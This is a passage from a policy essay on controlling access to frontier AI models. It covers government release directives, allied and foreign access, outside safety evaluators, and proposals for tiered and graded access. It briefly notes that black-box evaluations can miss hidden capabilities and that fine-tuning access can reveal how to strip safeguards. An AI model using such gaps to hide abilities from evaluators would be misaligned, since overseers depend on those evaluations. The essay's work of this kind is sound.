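Control over releases also gives officials political leverage, because a company that needs the government's goodwill to sell its product is less free to refuse other government requests. Before the June directive, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. This doesn't prove that Commerce was retaliating, and Commerce did restore both models. Wingrove and Metz report that Anthropic's chief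 executive, Dario Amodei, kept a low profile in the talks to reduce friction, though his profile should not matter under a process with clear rules.

The government may also become a part owner of OpenAI. Altman confirmed in July that the company was still discussing a government stake. If the government owned part of OpenAI while deciding when OpenAI's rivals could release models, it would profit from delaying those releases.

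The usual answer to these worries is to release strong models openly so that nobody can monopolize them, but this also gives attackers the same abilities. Toh and Jain add that a developer's safety test of an open-weight model does not cover versions that others have altered. Open release also spreads power less evenly than it seems, because a government or company with large data centers can run many more copies than a hospital can.

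How much power a tier concentrates depends on what the provider withholds. Fable's users can still do most kinds of work with the full model. During the GPT-5.6 preview, nobody outside the group of 20 could use the model at all. A lab that keeps its best model to itself gains even more power, especially if it uses that model to build the next one. Blocking a few dangerous abilities with classifiers is therefore much easier to justify than withholding a general-purpose model from the public.

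### Foreign governments

The June directive cut off users from allied countries such as Canada and Britain along with those from Russia and China. When Mythos 5 came back, only US organizations got it at first. Yet Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and it was testing Mythos 5 again in July. Foreign governments can evidently get access, but they depend on American companies and officials for it.

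The secret framework adds to this uncertainty. Conner asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments at all. If it does, an institute like AISI might have to wait until a model is public to test it, which would be too late to influence the release.

Countries that fear another cutoff have reason to build their own models. RUSI describes a European Commission package to support European technology, as well as plans by British companies, including BAE Systems, for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore's national program builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. These projects offer more independence than an account with an American provider, but they may provide weaker models for years. Many also began for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the June directive contributed to them.

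A restriction meant to keep American models away from China could therefore help Chinese companies win customers elsewhere. This argument applies mostly to general-purpose models. A ministry that wants help with paperwork can switch to Qwen without much loss, but one that needs to find unknown flaws in its power grid may have no good substitute for Mythos.

### Safety researchers outside the labs

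Independent researchers can check whether a developer has missed a danger or described one too favorably, but only if they can study the model, preferably before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often got little technical information and only days to work. AISI and the evaluation company Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model.

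Most evaluators can only send a model requests and read its answers. If the model fails a dangerous task, they may be unable to tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked it. They may then report that a dangerous model is safe. Turning off the safeguards helps, and so does access to the model's internal activity, but both make the evaluator's account more valuable to a thief.

Researchers also need strong models as tools, for instance to write experiments or look for flaws in other AI systems. The privileged programs at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly select people for their work in cybersecurity or biology. A group that studies whether models deceive their users doesn't obviously belong in either field, though Anthropic planned to favor safety testers in a later round of Glasswing.

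Suppose a lab's internal model lets its staff do a year's work in three months, while the best public model lets outsiders do the same work in six. The outsiders would fall behind even if they were equally skilled and numerous, and they would have trouble checking the lab's work before the next model arrived. This problem grows the more AI helps with research.

### Published criteria and appeals

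RUSI wants companies and governments to publish what triggers a review and what an organization must do to become a trusted partner, and to let those they turn down challenge the decision. It also wants access to follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only what their task requires and ending access when the task is done. Anthropic asked for something similar after the June directive. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for decisions based on verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions.

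The EU has published rules for its own access to models. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts to do so. Because these powers are public, an outsider can argue that the office has exceeded them, which is much harder with a secret threshold. But RUSI also notes that labs are reluctant to give a regulator access.

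The main weakness of appeals is that they are slow. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, so an excluded company that won its appeal after a month would have gained nothing. A fast provisional decision would help, but the people making it would have less time to check the applicant. Published criteria help a hostile state prepare a convincing false application, so the government would have to keep some of its checks secret. Published criteria can also be unfair, for example if they require a security department that only large organizations can afford.

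### Three tiers set by an outside body

Toh and Jain propose sorting AI systems into three tiers. The first is for learning, with limited abilities and open access. The second is for research and development, with checks that become stricter as the systems become more capable. The third is for frontier systems, which only vetted organizations could use, and the provider would record their use. An independent body, such as a national safety institute, would certify each system's tier so that nobody would have to trust developers to certify their own.

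The body would rate a system from 1 to 3 on each of four scales: capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest rating decides the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

A coding agent of moderate ability might score 2 for capability, 1 for consequences and 2 for use. If it can work for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation, it might also score 3 for autonomy, and that score alone would put it in the top tier. The rule prevents a developer from using three lower scores to offset one serious danger, but if applied strictly, it could also remove public access to ordinary coding agents.

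The proposal is better at sorting systems than people, since it doesn't specify what makes an organization worthy of the top tier, which was the question in the June disputes. Toh and Jain concede that their proposal concentrates capability in fewer hands, and they rely on a broad second tier and access for vetted researchers to reduce this concentration.

Enforcement is another problem. Toh and Jain compare their international standards body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that let computers communicate. Companies follow those rules because otherwise their products would not work together. An AI company has no similar reason to accept a ruling that it should sell to fewer people, so the body would need legal powers that no international organization now has.

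### Graded access for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues consider the narrower question of how much a developer should show outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so they propose three levels of access to clarify it.

| Level | What evaluators can examine | Information they get | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
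| AL1 | Requests and answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internal signals | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full internals, including the ability to fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

They treat the length of access separately from the kind of access, because an evaluator with full access to a model's internals for three days may learn less than one with ordinary access for a month.

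Deeper access to a model carries more security risk. Even limited internal signals can reveal the model's size and design, and someone who can fine-tune it may learn how to remove its safeguards. Developers could let evaluators run approved tests on the developers' own servers without giving them the weights, and could close the evaluators' accounts automatically afterwards. Setting up these protections takes staff time, which a company may be unwilling to spend just before a launch.

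The larger weakness is that the levels describe access but don't give anyone a right to it. A developer could still choose a friendly evaluator, grant it AL3 access and advertise the result. If developers had to publish the level they granted, it would at least be easier to recognize an evaluation done with poor access.

### Wider access for researchers

A broader proposal would give trusted safety researchers the same models that a lab's own staff use, for research as well as testing. Its supporters can argue that this adds little risk if there are few researchers compared with staff. If 5,000 employees have access and the lab adds 1,000 researchers who are equally likely to misuse their accounts or have them stolen, the expected number of misused or stolen accounts rises by 20%.

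But a university group may have weaker security than a lab. If each researcher's account were three times as likely to cause trouble as an employee's, the same expansion would raise the number by 60%. Researchers could reduce this risk by working in the lab's own secure environment, though the lab could then see their work before they published it.

Somebody would also have to decide who counts as a safety researcher. A lab may prefer people who rarely criticize it, and a government may prefer its own citizens. An independent panel could choose the researchers and publish its reasons, but its members would need to understand the work and have no financial ties to the labs, and few people meet both conditions. Researchers who depend on a lab for access may also hesitate to publish a damaging result, so the lab would have to promise not to cut them off for doing so.
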